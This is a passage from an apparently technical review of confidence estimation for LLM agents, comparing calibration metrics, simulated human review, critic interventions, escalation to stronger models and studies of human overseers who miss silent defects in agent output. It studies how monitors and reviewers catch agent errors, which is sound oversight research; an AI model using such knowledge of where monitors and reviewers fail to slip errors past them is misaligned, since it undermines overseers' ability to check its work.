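Zeng and colleagues report no random-review baseline for this test, although they could calculate one from the same runs. Without it, readers can't tell how much of a method's share is due to its ranking. At m = 1, for example, perplexity finds the mistake in 30% of the tasks that have exactly one. Reviewing one step at random would do about as well if those runs were typically three or four steps long.

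AMEX, the benchmark of phone tasks, leaves more room for differences between methods because 20.6% of its 1,000 tasks succeed without review. Zeng and colleagues report results with review for five methods.

| Method | ECE | Brier | AUC | Success, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | Share of gain, m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience bank | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.776 | 33.4% | 44.7% | 54.6% | 55% | 65% |
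| Reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.223 | 0.765 | 33.8% | 44.7% | 53.3% | 57% | 63% |
| Stated confidence | 0.216 | 0.228 | 0.762 | 32.0% | 43.2% | 52.6% | 49% | 61% |
| Perplexity | 0.233 | 0.275 | 0.683 | 28.8% | 38.2% | 49.0% | 35% | 54% |
| Entropy | 0.211 | 0.247 | 0.616 | 27.0% | 32.4% | 42.0% | 27% | 41% |
| Oracle | | | | 43.9% | 60.7% | 72.9% | 100% | 100% |

### Where the metrics and the rescues disagree

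On the same Mind2Web actions, P(True) beats reasoning first on all three metrics and rescues more tasks with one review. It falls behind with two reviews (11.5% against 11.6%) and with three (22.0% against 22.6%). On AMEX, the experience bank has the best metrics but is 0.4 points behind reasoning first with one review.

The reversal is larger between entropy and perplexity on AMEX. Entropy has the better ECE and Brier score, but at three reviews it rescues 70 fewer tasks than perplexity. AUC ranks perplexity higher, in line with the number of tasks rescued.

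AUC generally predicts fairly well how the methods rank by task success. Five of the Mind2Web methods score identical actions, and with one review their ranking by success matches their ranking by AUC exactly. The same is true of all five AMEX methods with three reviews. Pooled AUC evidently reflects some of what makes a score useful to a reviewer, though on Mind2Web an AUC gap of 0.36 between the experience bank and perplexity corresponds to a difference of only three points in success.

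Stated confidence and PRO must be considered separately because their main metrics are computed on their own actions. In the review test, every method starts from the same 2.1% success rate, which suggests that they all rank the same runs. Stated confidence has a pooled AUC of only 0.502 but the second-best success rate at three reviews, though the two figures may have been measured on different steps.

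### How much a few tasks can prove

The review results have no confidence intervals, and several gaps are tiny. When two methods rank the same runs, only the tasks that one rescues and the other doesn't help show which is better. Reasoning first rescues about six more Mind2Web tasks than P(True) at three reviews. Even if they disagreed on only eight tasks, seven to one, a sign test would give p = 0.07. The one-task gap at two reviews and the four-task gap on AMEX are even weaker evidence. These reversals therefore show that the orders can differ in a sample, but not that one method is better for reviewers.

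The entropy result on AMEX is much more certain, because a gap of 70 tasks is too large to be due to chance, however much the two sets of rescued tasks overlap.

The live-website test has 232 tasks, each worth 0.4 percentage points, and can barely separate the methods. Without review, 38 tasks succeed. After three reviews, 42 succeed with the experience bank, 41 with either stated confidence or PRO, and 39 with each of the other methods. The oracle reaches 52.

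The key-node labels cause another problem on live websites if the simulation uses them. Under these labels, a run's wrong steps all come at its end, so someone who reviewed the last three steps of every run would match the oracle. The simulation would also count a run as successful if it stopped at the last key node it reached, even if it had missed others.

The test rewards scores that order steps well within a task, as Zeng and colleagues say. They also say their method provides this order, but they report no within-task AUC, and the method's small leads on Mind2Web are weak evidence that it orders steps much better than its rivals.

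### What the simulated review assumes

On Mind2Web, every step must match the recording, so the reviewer may use a check to "correct" a good alternative step. The 2.1% success rate without review therefore measures agreement with the recording, and the real success rate could be quite different.

The reviewer also sees the confidences for the whole run before choosing a step. In the hotel booking, the lowest confidence was 0.60 at step 2, but a reviewer watching the run live couldn't have known then that no later step would score lower. A live system has to decide at each step, usually with a threshold, so it needs the confidence values themselves to be meaningful as well as their order.

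The analysis also assumes that correcting a step leaves the rest of the run unchanged, which is a more serious simplification on live websites than on Mind2Web's recorded pages.

Finally, these results assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the reviewer instead repaired each wrong step with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the oracle's success on Mind2Web at three reviews would drop from 34.9% to 22.6%. That is lower than the 23.7% the experience bank reaches with a perfect reviewer, so a moderate loss of reviewing skill can cancel the whole benefit of choosing steps perfectly.

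### Letting the agent try again

In the third test, the agent retries selected steps without being given the right action. Zeng and colleagues took 200 Mind2Web tasks with 1,613 steps, of which 18.3% were right, and selected the share of steps with the lowest confidence. For each one, the agent got a generic message that a reviewer had flagged the step, then proposed an action once more. The message was the same for every method, so only the choice of steps differed. This test does include a random baseline.

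| Selection | Right steps, 10% regenerated | 25% regenerated | 50% regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience bank | 20.1% | 23.4% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning first | 19.9% | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| P(True) | 19.4% | 21.2% | 23.4% |
| Perplexity | 18.2% | 17.9% | 19.4% |
| Entropy | 18.0% | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| Random | 18.5% | 19.7% | 21.5% |
| Oracle | 20.2% | 23.6% | 27.7% |

The experience bank achieves about 95% of the oracle's gain at the two smaller budgets. This is less impressive given that more than 80% of all steps are wrong, so it isn't hard to fill a small budget with wrong ones. The oracle also isn't a true upper limit, because it identifies which steps are wrong but not which of them the agent can fix.

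Second attempts usually fail. The oracle selects only wrong steps, so it can't spoil right ones, but only about one in five of the steps it selects becomes right. Random selection gives half of all steps a second attempt, for a net gain of about 52 right steps. If the agent fixes randomly chosen wrong steps at the same rate, it must also have spoiled roughly half of the right steps it reconsidered.

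Zeng and colleagues measure the share of correct steps on unchanged pages. They don't report how many of the 200 tasks would have succeeded, and they leave live intervention for future work.

### When the run continues after a warning

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict from each step whether the run would fail, then tested it during real runs. Its AUC was 0.936 on 1,372 held-out samples, drawn from only 21 tasks. If the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

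On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, no version did better than leaving the agent alone. The success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, where the agents usually failed even without review, success rose at best from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. Then

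change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a 50-task trial on ALFWorld, the agent's failure rate without intervention (p) was about 0.89. Intervening rescued a failing run with probability of about 0.12 (r) and ruined a successful one with probability of about 0.56 (d). The expected change in success rate is 0.107 − 0.062, a gain of 4.5 points, because most runs were failing to begin with. With the same r and d, intervening would lower the success rate of an agent that failed less than 82% of the time. The simulated perfect reviewer never ruins a successful run, because d is set to zero by assumption.

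The critic's skill had little effect on the harm. In one comparison with Qwen-3-8B, success was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same rate. Even intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail raised success by four to eight points across the three agents. Better calibration didn't reliably help either. For GLM-4.7, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.355 to 0.150, but success on HotpotQA when actions were undone fell from 70.3% to 68.7%. Nearly all the damage came from interventions at the first two steps, often because the agent abandoned an answer that was already correct.

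Confidence may still be useful for choosing when to step in, because the agent in these results received a warning but no better action. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a weak agent hand over to Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Their signal compares the weak model's internal state with its states in past successes and failures. At single steps, the signal's AUC was only 0.609 for one weak agent and 0.575 for another. Yet across four weak agents, the whole system beat random escalation of the same share of tasks by 6.6 to 11.9 points.

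Only part of the gain comes from the step signal. The system also decides from the task description whether to hand over at the start, uses a manager to divide tasks into parts, and monitors the strong agent after the handover. Without this monitoring, success for the agent with the largest lead falls from 73.7% to 67.9%, compared with 61.7% for random escalation. In a separate test that isolated timing, on the tasks the system handed over most often, success was 64.6% with the system's own timing and 60.4% with shuffled timing. Wang and colleagues give no interval for this difference.

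In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026), a strong model replaced single actions of a weak model, which then resumed control. On 100 scripted tasks averaging 4.1 steps, replacing the 30% of actions that seemed most likely to fail gave 69% success, compared with 60% when the same share of actions was replaced at random. The interval for the difference includes zero (−0.6 to 18.8 points, p = 0.108), so the advantage over random choice is plausible but not established.

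A smaller experiment by Younesi sets the metrics beside success directly, on 52 tasks that each require one step.

| Information used for the score | AUC | ECE | Success | Steps sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.829 | 0.212 | 82.7% | 30.8% |
| All except the risk of the action | 0.886 | 0.119 | 82.7% | 30.8% |
| Token probabilities only | 0.565 | 0.078 | 76.9% | 28.8% |

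The score with the best ECE has the lowest success, and in the first two rows a higher AUC brings no extra success. One task is worth 1.9 points, so the last row differs from the others by three tasks. Pooled ranking is the relevant ability here because all tasks share the budget and each has only one step, which leaves no order within a task to rank.

Timing can matter even when the critic stays the same. In an example from *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), moving the critique from step 3 to step 4 raised average success on multi-step questions from 17.75% to 30.88%. The wording of the feedback matters too. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic that gave generic feedback wrongly blocked 9.4% of actions, compared with 2.9% for one that named the specific problem. More runs also succeeded with the specific feedback.

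An agent can fix a step and still fail the task. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, fed error messages back to agents and allowed retries. On spreadsheet tasks, an agent repaired about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook. *Wink* (2026), a 15-day trial with live users of a coding agent, reports a recovery rate of 90.93% after a single automatic intervention. Recovery here means that a language model judged the agent to have stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress, so the rate doesn't measure how many tasks succeeded.

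### Human reviewers

In *OS-Kairos*, the closest live counterpart to the simulated review, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to score each action from 1 to 5 and ask for help when the score was low. In a test of 50 instructions on real phones, the agent completed 70% of the tasks with a human helper and 32% with GPT-4o as the helper. The original agent completed 26% without help, and GPT-4o acting alone completed 36%.

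The 38-point gap between the two helpers is far larger than any gap between confidence methods in the simulated reviews. But Cheng and colleagues didn't test a human who helped at randomly chosen steps, so their result shows the value of human help but not how much the confidence scores contributed.

A helper who takes over a step that the agent finds difficult has an easier job than a reviewer who must notice a plausible mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. In three user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the recorded steps of a computer-use agent and missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface helped them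 find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

People also intervene for reasons that a step label may not capture. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who asked for toothpaste and didn't realise they cared about the brand until they saw the agent choosing one. The agent's click could match the instruction and still need correcting.

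*READY or Not* (2026) models business agents that send whole cases to human review. When the reviewers' assumed success rate falls from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rises by 23 percentage points. At 80%, no policy that still lets the agent handle some cases alone gets more than 77.5% of all cases right. Which cases go to review also matters. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems in the same project differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy without help, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

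## Does confidence read the attempt, or only the task and the step number?

An agent can forecast its own success accurately without judging the attempt in progress. It may recognise that a task is hard, or its forecast may change with the step number, which predicts success by itself because failed runs tend to be long. Hathidara separated these possibilities by having an agent attempt the same tasks several times. On ALFWorld, a household simulation, training the agent to forecast its success made it much better calibrated and helped it recognise hard tasks sooner, but did not detectably improve its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

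### Four AUCs for one confidence

In this protocol, every step inherits the outcome of its run, so AUC measures how reliably steps of successful runs get higher confidence than steps of failed ones. The four versions differ in which steps they compare:

- Pooled AUC compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run, whatever the tasks.
- Between-task AUC first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so only the agent's rating of whole tasks matters.
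- Within-task AUC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. Tasks with only one kind of outcome drop out.
- Depth-matched within-task AUC also requires the two steps to have the same number, such as the fourth step of each attempt.

Suppose the booking agent fails at the Shanghai task once and succeeds on a second attempt. Within-task AUC compares steps from the failed attempt with steps from the successful one. It doesn't compare the wrong click with the five right ones in the same attempt. If the value is high, a supervisor could therefore use the confidence scores to decide which attempt to abandon, but not which click to correct.

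Hathidara computed each AUC over all steps, the first three steps, and the first step alone. The baseline replaces confidence with the negative step number, so earlier steps always rank higher.

### Why the step number predicts success

The untrained agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and attempted 128 held-out ALFWorld tasks. Over all steps, the step number predicted success better than the agent's confidence did.

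| Comparison | Steps | AUC of confidence | AUC of step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Within-task | All | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched within-task | All | 0.633 | 0.5 by definition |
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.499 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.825 | – |
| Within-task | First three | 0.606 | – |

The baseline does well because only long runs contain late steps, and long runs usually fail. Suppose one attempt succeeds after a steps and another fails after b steps, where b is at least a. Step i of the successful attempt ranks above the b − i later steps of the failed one and ties with one step. Adding this up over all a steps and dividing by the a × b pairs gives

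AUC of the step number = 1 − a / (2b)

With 8 steps in the success and 30 in the failure, the AUC is 0.87, even though the confidence is based on the step number alone. If only the first three steps of each attempt are compared, the AUC is 0.5. A confidence score with an AUC above 0.5 on those steps must depend on something other than the step number.

A live monitor can count steps, so the baseline is a fair comparison. But the count only becomes informative after many steps, when much of the budget is already used.

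The depth-matched result suggests that the untrained agent's confidence does contain some information about the attempt. The interval for its AUC runs from 0.565 to 0.715, which excludes the chance level of 0.5, and a larger 14B model has a similar AUC of 0.616 (0.572 to 0.667). This information seems to appear after the opening steps, since the 14B model's within-task AUC on the first three steps was 0.456, no better than guessing.

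Confidence is also confounded with position in recorded runs. Hathidara trained separate agents on recordings from ALFWorld, the text adventures of TextWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, and their pooled AUCs were 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850. A simple regression on the step number and the length of the model's output scored higher on the first two and lower on WebShop, with AUCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that these two variables predict, its AUC was still 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the trained confidence contained some information beyond position and length. The recordings had only one run per task, so we can't tell from them whether that information was about the task or the attempt.

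The step number can also mislead when runs from different agents are mixed. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that every agent's runs grow longer as tasks get harder. Yet on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps on average than the unsuccessful ones. A long run may mean that the task is hard, or that the agent is thorough enough to finish it.

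### What training changed on ALFWorld

During training, the agent attempted each task six times. For every step it received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², or one minus the step's contribution to the Brier score, where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The training algorithm made outputs more likely if they earned more than the task's average reward. Four versions of the agent were trained with different terms added to this reward, for example to discourage confidences near 0 and 1 or to give successes and failures equal weight. A fifth, the format-only control, was rewarded for solving tasks and for writing its confidence in the right format, whatever number it wrote.

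| Version | ECE, all steps | Pooled AUC, first three steps | Between-task AUC, first three | Within-task AUC, first three (tasks) | Within-task change on shared tasks (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.419 | 0.689 | 0.825 | 0.606 (20) | – |
| Format-only control | 0.429 | 0.708 | 0.858 | 0.571 (15) | −0.054 (8) |
| Brier + spread | 0.115 | 0.761 | 0.862 | 0.585 (20) | −0.059 (12) |
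| Balanced Brier | 0.114 | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.657 (19) | −0.026 (11) |
| Brier + dispersion | 0.054 | 0.790 | 0.897 | 0.661 (15) | −0.092 (7) |
| Balanced + dispersion | 0.053 | 0.737 | 0.848 | 0.587 (20) | −0.031 (13) |

A constant forecast could have achieved the same large drop in ECE. The untrained agent's mean confidence was 0.475, while only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs. That gap of 0.418 accounts for almost all of its ECE of 0.419. Training lowered the mean confidence to between 0.082 and 0.163. The Brier score over all steps also fell to about the level of a constant forecast.

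The first three steps allow a fairer comparison because long failed runs don't dominate them. On those steps, training lowered the Brier score from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. A constant forecast equal to each version's success rate would score about 0.153 to 0.162. The trained versions beat their constants by 3% to 12%, while the untrained agent did more than 40% worse than its own. Training therefore added some forecasting ability, but far less than one would infer from the raw drop in Brier score.

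Pooled AUC on the first three steps rose in all four versions, and every interval for the gain excludes zero. Most of the improvement seems to come from the first step. With randomness turned off, the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 50 at that step on each of 64 tasks, and it began to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones only after some feedback. Training raised the pooled AUC at the first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Within tasks, first-step AUC stayed between 0.450 and 0.602, with every interval including 0.5, so the pooled gain at that step came from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones earlier.

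Calibration training didn't clearly improve how well confidence ranked tasks by their chance of success. The format-only control had a between-task AUC of 0.858, about the same as three of the four calibrated versions, and only Brier + dispersion improved reliably on the untrained agent. If a developer attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, 36.2% of attempts would succeed with the untrained agent and 34.9% to 36.2% with the trained versions. High confidence at individual steps did become a better sign of success after training. Among the 10% most confident early steps, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

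Hathidara chose within-task AUC on the first three steps as the main test in advance, and no version passed it. In the table, Brier + dispersion rises from 0.606 to 0.661 but shows a change of −0.092, because these figures cover different sets of tasks. A task counts toward an agent's AUC only if that agent both succeeded and failed at it. The change covers only the seven tasks where both agents had mixed outcomes, and on those the trained agent did worse, with an interval from −0.262 to 0.062. The intervals for all four versions extend to gains of about 0.06, so a modest improvement remains possible. Intervals based on seven to thirteen tasks are also unreliable, and Hathidara trained each version only once.

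One comparison does favor the calibration reward. On the first three steps, Brier + dispersion had a within-task AUC 0.127 higher than the format-only control, with an interval from 0.062 to 0.189. This is weak evidence that the reward taught the agent anything about its attempts, because the comparison used five tasks and the control scored lower than the untrained agent.

The reward gives a reason to expect this pattern. If the agent succeeds at a task in one attempt out of five and can't tell which attempt is going well, its best policy is to state 0.2 at every step of every attempt. That forecast is perfectly calibrated and distinguishes the task from easier ones, but its within-task AUC is 0.5.

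### A gain on TextWorld, from below chance

Hathidara repeated the live training on TextWorld with the Brier + spread reward, and this time the early within-task AUC improved. On tasks with mixed outcomes before and after training, it rose by 0.265 at the first step (interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps (0.010 to 0.130). The gain had almost disappeared by the fifth step, and the change over the whole run was −0.029.

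The absolute values are less encouraging. Over the first three steps, within-task AUC rose from 0.476, slightly below chance, to 0.506, about chance. The format-only control reached 0.517 without any reward for accurate confidence. Hathidara considered whether the gain came from the agent omitting its confidence less often, since missing values count as 0.5, but couldn't separate this from an effect of the calibration reward using the data. Training did little for the agent's judgment of individual attempts, but it improved the agent's play, raising its success rate from 14.6% to 26.2%.

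### Larger sets of repeated attempts

Twenty tasks with mixed outcomes are too few to answer the question, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had far more data. Their three main collections contain 926, 1,741 and 500 model-task pairs with both successful and failed runs. They tested predictors trained on the agents' behavior, published monitoring systems and predictors based on models' internal states. Early in a run, the monitors' within-task AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.55. The AUCs rose later in the run and were higher for weaker agents.

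A predictor given only how often each model failed each task reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.945, with a within-task AUC of exactly 0.5. The pooled AUCs reported for recent monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94, a range this predictor reaches without any information from the run. Real predictors don't have the failure rates in advance, but they can infer a good deal about them from task descriptions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a model that reached 0.841 on unseen coding tasks using only properties of the task.

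They also replayed the recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Stopping unpromising runs early helped only when within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, well above what the early monitors achieved. Allocating tokens by predicted task difficulty worked better than stopping runs.

A run may already have gone wrong when these early scores are low. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) repeatedly continued 47 failed coding runs, each 40 to 100 steps long, from different points and measured how often they still succeeded. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and in four runs it came within the first five steps. A monitor that sees each run only once has much less information, but in many of these runs there was something to notice well before the end.

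### Calibration can change along the run

Lin and colleagues propose measuring how well confidence in eventual success is calibrated at checkpoints along the run. Their metric, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), pairs the confidence at each checkpoint with the run's final outcome and computes ECE from all the pairs. The checkpoints must not depend on the confidence being tested. If every step is a checkpoint, TC-ECE is pooled ECE with run outcomes as labels, which is what Hathidara reports.

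TC-ECE can miss opposite errors at different stages of a run. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.65 at 100 opening steps, 80% of which belong to successful runs, and at 100 late steps, 50% of which do. All 200 steps fall into the same bin, where 65% belong to successful runs, so TC-ECE is 0. But the agent is underconfident by 0.15 at the opening steps and overconfident by 0.15 at the late ones. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also computing the signed gap at each step number, which is mean confidence minus the success rate of the runs that reach that step.

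In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions with a search tool, taking at most six steps on each. It succeeded on 65.7% of them, and its TC-ECE was 0.125.

| Step | Success rate | Mean confidence | Runs | Signed gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 49.0% | 300 | −0.166 | −0.072 |
| 2 | 65.9% | 63.4% | 299 | −0.025 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 68.0% | 84.2% | 256 | +0.163 | +0.014 |
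| 4 | 34.5% | 62.4% | 55 | +0.278 | +0.263 |
| 5 | 27.6% | 55.9% | 29 | +0.283 | +0.316 |
| 6 | 13.3% | 45.3% | 15 | +0.320 | +0.414 |

Weighted by the number of runs, the six gaps average only +0.013, so the agent looks almost unbiased overall. The last column shows the gaps after isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the success rate observed around that value, without reversing the order of any two confidences. It cut TC-ECE to 0.028, close to perfect, but left a gap of more than 0.25 at each of the last three steps. Trust based on the pooled score would therefore be most misplaced in runs where the agent was struggling.

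The late gap arises partly because most successful runs had finished by step 3, so the runs that reach step 4 are a different group. The agent lowered its confidence in the longer runs, but not by nearly enough, so it did not fully account for what could be inferred from the step number alone.

A separate ECE for each step number doesn't reveal this pattern reliably, because small groups inflate ECE. The largest ECE among steps with at least 30 runs was 2.3 times the pooled value, but when Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated agent with the same numbers of runs, the median ratio was 2.2. The minimum of 30 runs also excluded steps 5 and 6, which had the largest signed gaps. A signed gap needs no bins and can be estimated from fewer runs, so it is better to report it with the number of runs than to leave the last steps out.

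Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model accessed in August 2026, and ran two smaller models on ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, the early gap covers steps 1–2 on HotpotQA and steps 1–10 on ALFWorld, and the late gap covers steps 4–6 on HotpotQA and steps 41–50 on ALFWorld.

| Model and benchmark | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
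|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four agents became more overconfident towards the end. Only the two Qwen models started out underconfident, so only their early and late errors could cancel. Gemini was overconfident at every step, and its TC-ECE was twice that of Qwen2.5-32B, even though it answered more questions correctly. Gemini's gap between confidence and accuracy at late steps is uncertain, because only 13 of its checkpoints came that late.

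On ALFWorld, the agents also stated how likely each action was to be right. This step-correctness confidence erred in the opposite direction from their forecasts for the whole run. Qwen3.5-9B's step-correctness confidence was too low at all 50 step numbers, by an average of 0.225 early on and 0.311 late, while its forecast for the whole run became far too high. The two kinds of confidence therefore need separate evaluations.

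### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues also fitted a forecast that uses only the step number. On ALFWorld, its AUC was clearly higher than that of stated confidence (0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama). With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, where two thirds of runs took exactly three steps, stated confidence had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.562), but the step number had the better Brier score (0.228 against 0.251). Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A constant forecast would have had a Brier score of about 0.234, which is better than stated confidence and only slightly worse than the step number. With Gemini, whose runs were even shorter, the step number had an AUC of 0.495, and stated confidence ranked runs significantly better.

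Llama's AUC of 0.293 is so far below chance that reversing its confidence would have produced a decent predictor. The signed gaps imply that its mean confidence rose from roughly 0.6 in the first ten steps to above 0.83 in the last ten, even though the runs still going by then had mostly failed. That rise may explain the low AUC, since it would lower the pooled figure even if confidence ranked attempts sensibly at any given step. A depth-matched AUC would show whether Llama's confidence ranked attempts badly at the same step or only rose with the step number.

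After isotonic regression, Llama's confidence was well calibrated but uninformative. Its TC-ECE was below 0.001, but its AUC was 0.498 and its Brier score was 0.098, the same as a constant confidence would get. Isotonic regression can't reverse a ranking, so it flattened the confidence to nearly the base rate.

A comparison with the step number should not use the run's total length, which is unknown during the run. On HotpotQA, adding total length raised the baseline's AUC from 0.562 to 0.645. Runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with only 13% for runs that reached the six-step limit, so total length reveals much about the outcome.

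### Early confidence in long research tasks

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues measured how well confidence predicts success at different points in much longer runs. Five open models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, attempted each research question from three benchmarks eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At the last step, stated confidence predicted success with a mean AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and the four signals based on token probabilities all had AUCs of at most 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined the five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

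These AUCs pool different tasks, so an agent that could recognise hard questions should have scored well even if it couldn't tell how its own attempt was going. On ALFWorld, Hathidara's untrained agent reached a between-task AUC of 0.825 within three steps. The research agents apparently had trouble recognising even which questions were hard.

The wording of the prompt could be partly responsible, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the main experiment, the agent stated how likely the current search was to return useful information, which is closer to step-correctness confidence than to a forecast of success. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts about the final answer, with one model on two benchmarks, and found the same weak start and sharp rise at the end.

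Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another, which makes earlier confidence irrelevant. They searched for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 87% of the runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research questions, with 8.5 switches per run on average. For one model, they grouped questions by difficulty and compared confidence just before the last switch with confidence five steps after it. The AUC rose from 0.490 to 0.742 on hard questions, from 0.539 to 0.821 on medium ones and from 0.567 to 0.766 on easy ones, so difficulty alone can't explain the rise. But steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, where the agent has more evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching.

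Command-line tasks on Terminal-Bench fit the explanation better. Agents switched about a quarter as often there as on BrowseComp, and the AUC of stated confidence was already between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models halfway through the run. Early mistakes may also affect the outcome more because actions on a computer leave lasting changes.

Li and colleagues' agents became less overconfident towards the end of a run, unlike Lin and colleagues' agents. Their mean confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the last step, while the success rate was 31%. Li and colleagues measured position as a percentage of the finished run, so the same runs appear at every point and the success rate stays fixed, whereas Lin and colleagues used the step number, so successful runs leave the sample as they finish. Only the step number can be used in live monitoring, because the halfway point of a run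 isn't known until the run is over.

Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final confidence and restarting the task if it is low. With two models on all three benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped mid-run, and took a similar number of steps. They also had a second model watch for repeated failed searches. Halfway through the run, this signal had an AUC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. Since hard questions produce more failed searches, the monitor may have detected difficult tasks rather than bad attempts.

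### A labelling rule that rewards the step number

Step-correctness confidence can also rely on the step number if the labels depend on position. *WebCanvas* (2024) introduced Mind2Web-Live, a dataset of 542 live web tasks. On this dataset, Zeng and colleagues label a run's steps as right up to the last key node it reaches and as wrong afterwards. A confidence of 1/i at step i would therefore have a within-run AUC of 1 in every run that contains both labels, without using any information about the page or the task. This AUC is deduced from the labeling rule, not measured.

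The step-number baseline's pooled AUC would depend on where the last key nodes fall. Consider three hypothetical runs of 12 steps, about the average length with GPT-5.4. One run reaches no key node, one reaches its last at step 4 and one at step 7. This makes 11 of the 36 steps right, or 31%, close to the actual 30%. Ranking by step number correctly orders 238 of the 275 pairs of a right and a wrong step, counting ties as half, for a pooled AUC of 0.87. The best method that Zeng and colleagues tested with GPT-5.4, their experience bank, reached 0.764. Real runs vary more than these three, so the baseline's actual AUC could be higher or lower, but it could plausibly beat every published method.

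Step position may have raised the bank's own AUC. Under the judge's labels, that AUC fell by 0.075 to 0.097 with all three models, while the AUC of the method that reasons about an action before giving a number rose with all three. But the judge also accepts about twice as many steps as the key-node rule, which could have changed the AUCs for reasons unrelated to position. Zeng and colleagues could test for a position effect by computing the AUC of the step number under both sets of labels.

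## Can step confidences be turned into a probability that the task succeeds?

Multiplying step confidences gives the probability that the task succeeds only if errors at different steps are independent and a single wrong step ruins the task. Under those conditions, four steps at 0.9 give 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Agents often violate both conditions, and overconfident steps can distort the product even more than dependence between errors does. A developer can instead reduce a run's confidences to one number and calibrate it against outcomes, or ask the agent at every step how likely the task is to succeed and score those forecasts. Both methods can give better probabilities of success, but neither is designed to show a reviewer which step to check.

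### Why calibrated steps are not enough

Suppose an agent always takes two steps, the task needs both to be right, and each is right half the time. The agent states a confidence of 0.5 for each step, so its step confidence is perfectly calibrated. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one coin toss decides both steps. If heads makes both steps right and tails makes both wrong, the task succeeds half the time. If heads makes only step 1 right and tails makes only step 2 right, the task never succeeds. The product of the confidences is 1/4 in both cases. Pooled ECE, Brier score and AUC are also the same in both cases (0, 0.25 and 0.5), so they don't distinguish an agent that succeeds half the time from one that always fails.

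For two steps, the missing information is the correlation ρ between their labels. If the steps are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 1/2 this is 1/4 + ρ/4, which gives 1/2 for ρ = 1 and 0 for ρ = −1.

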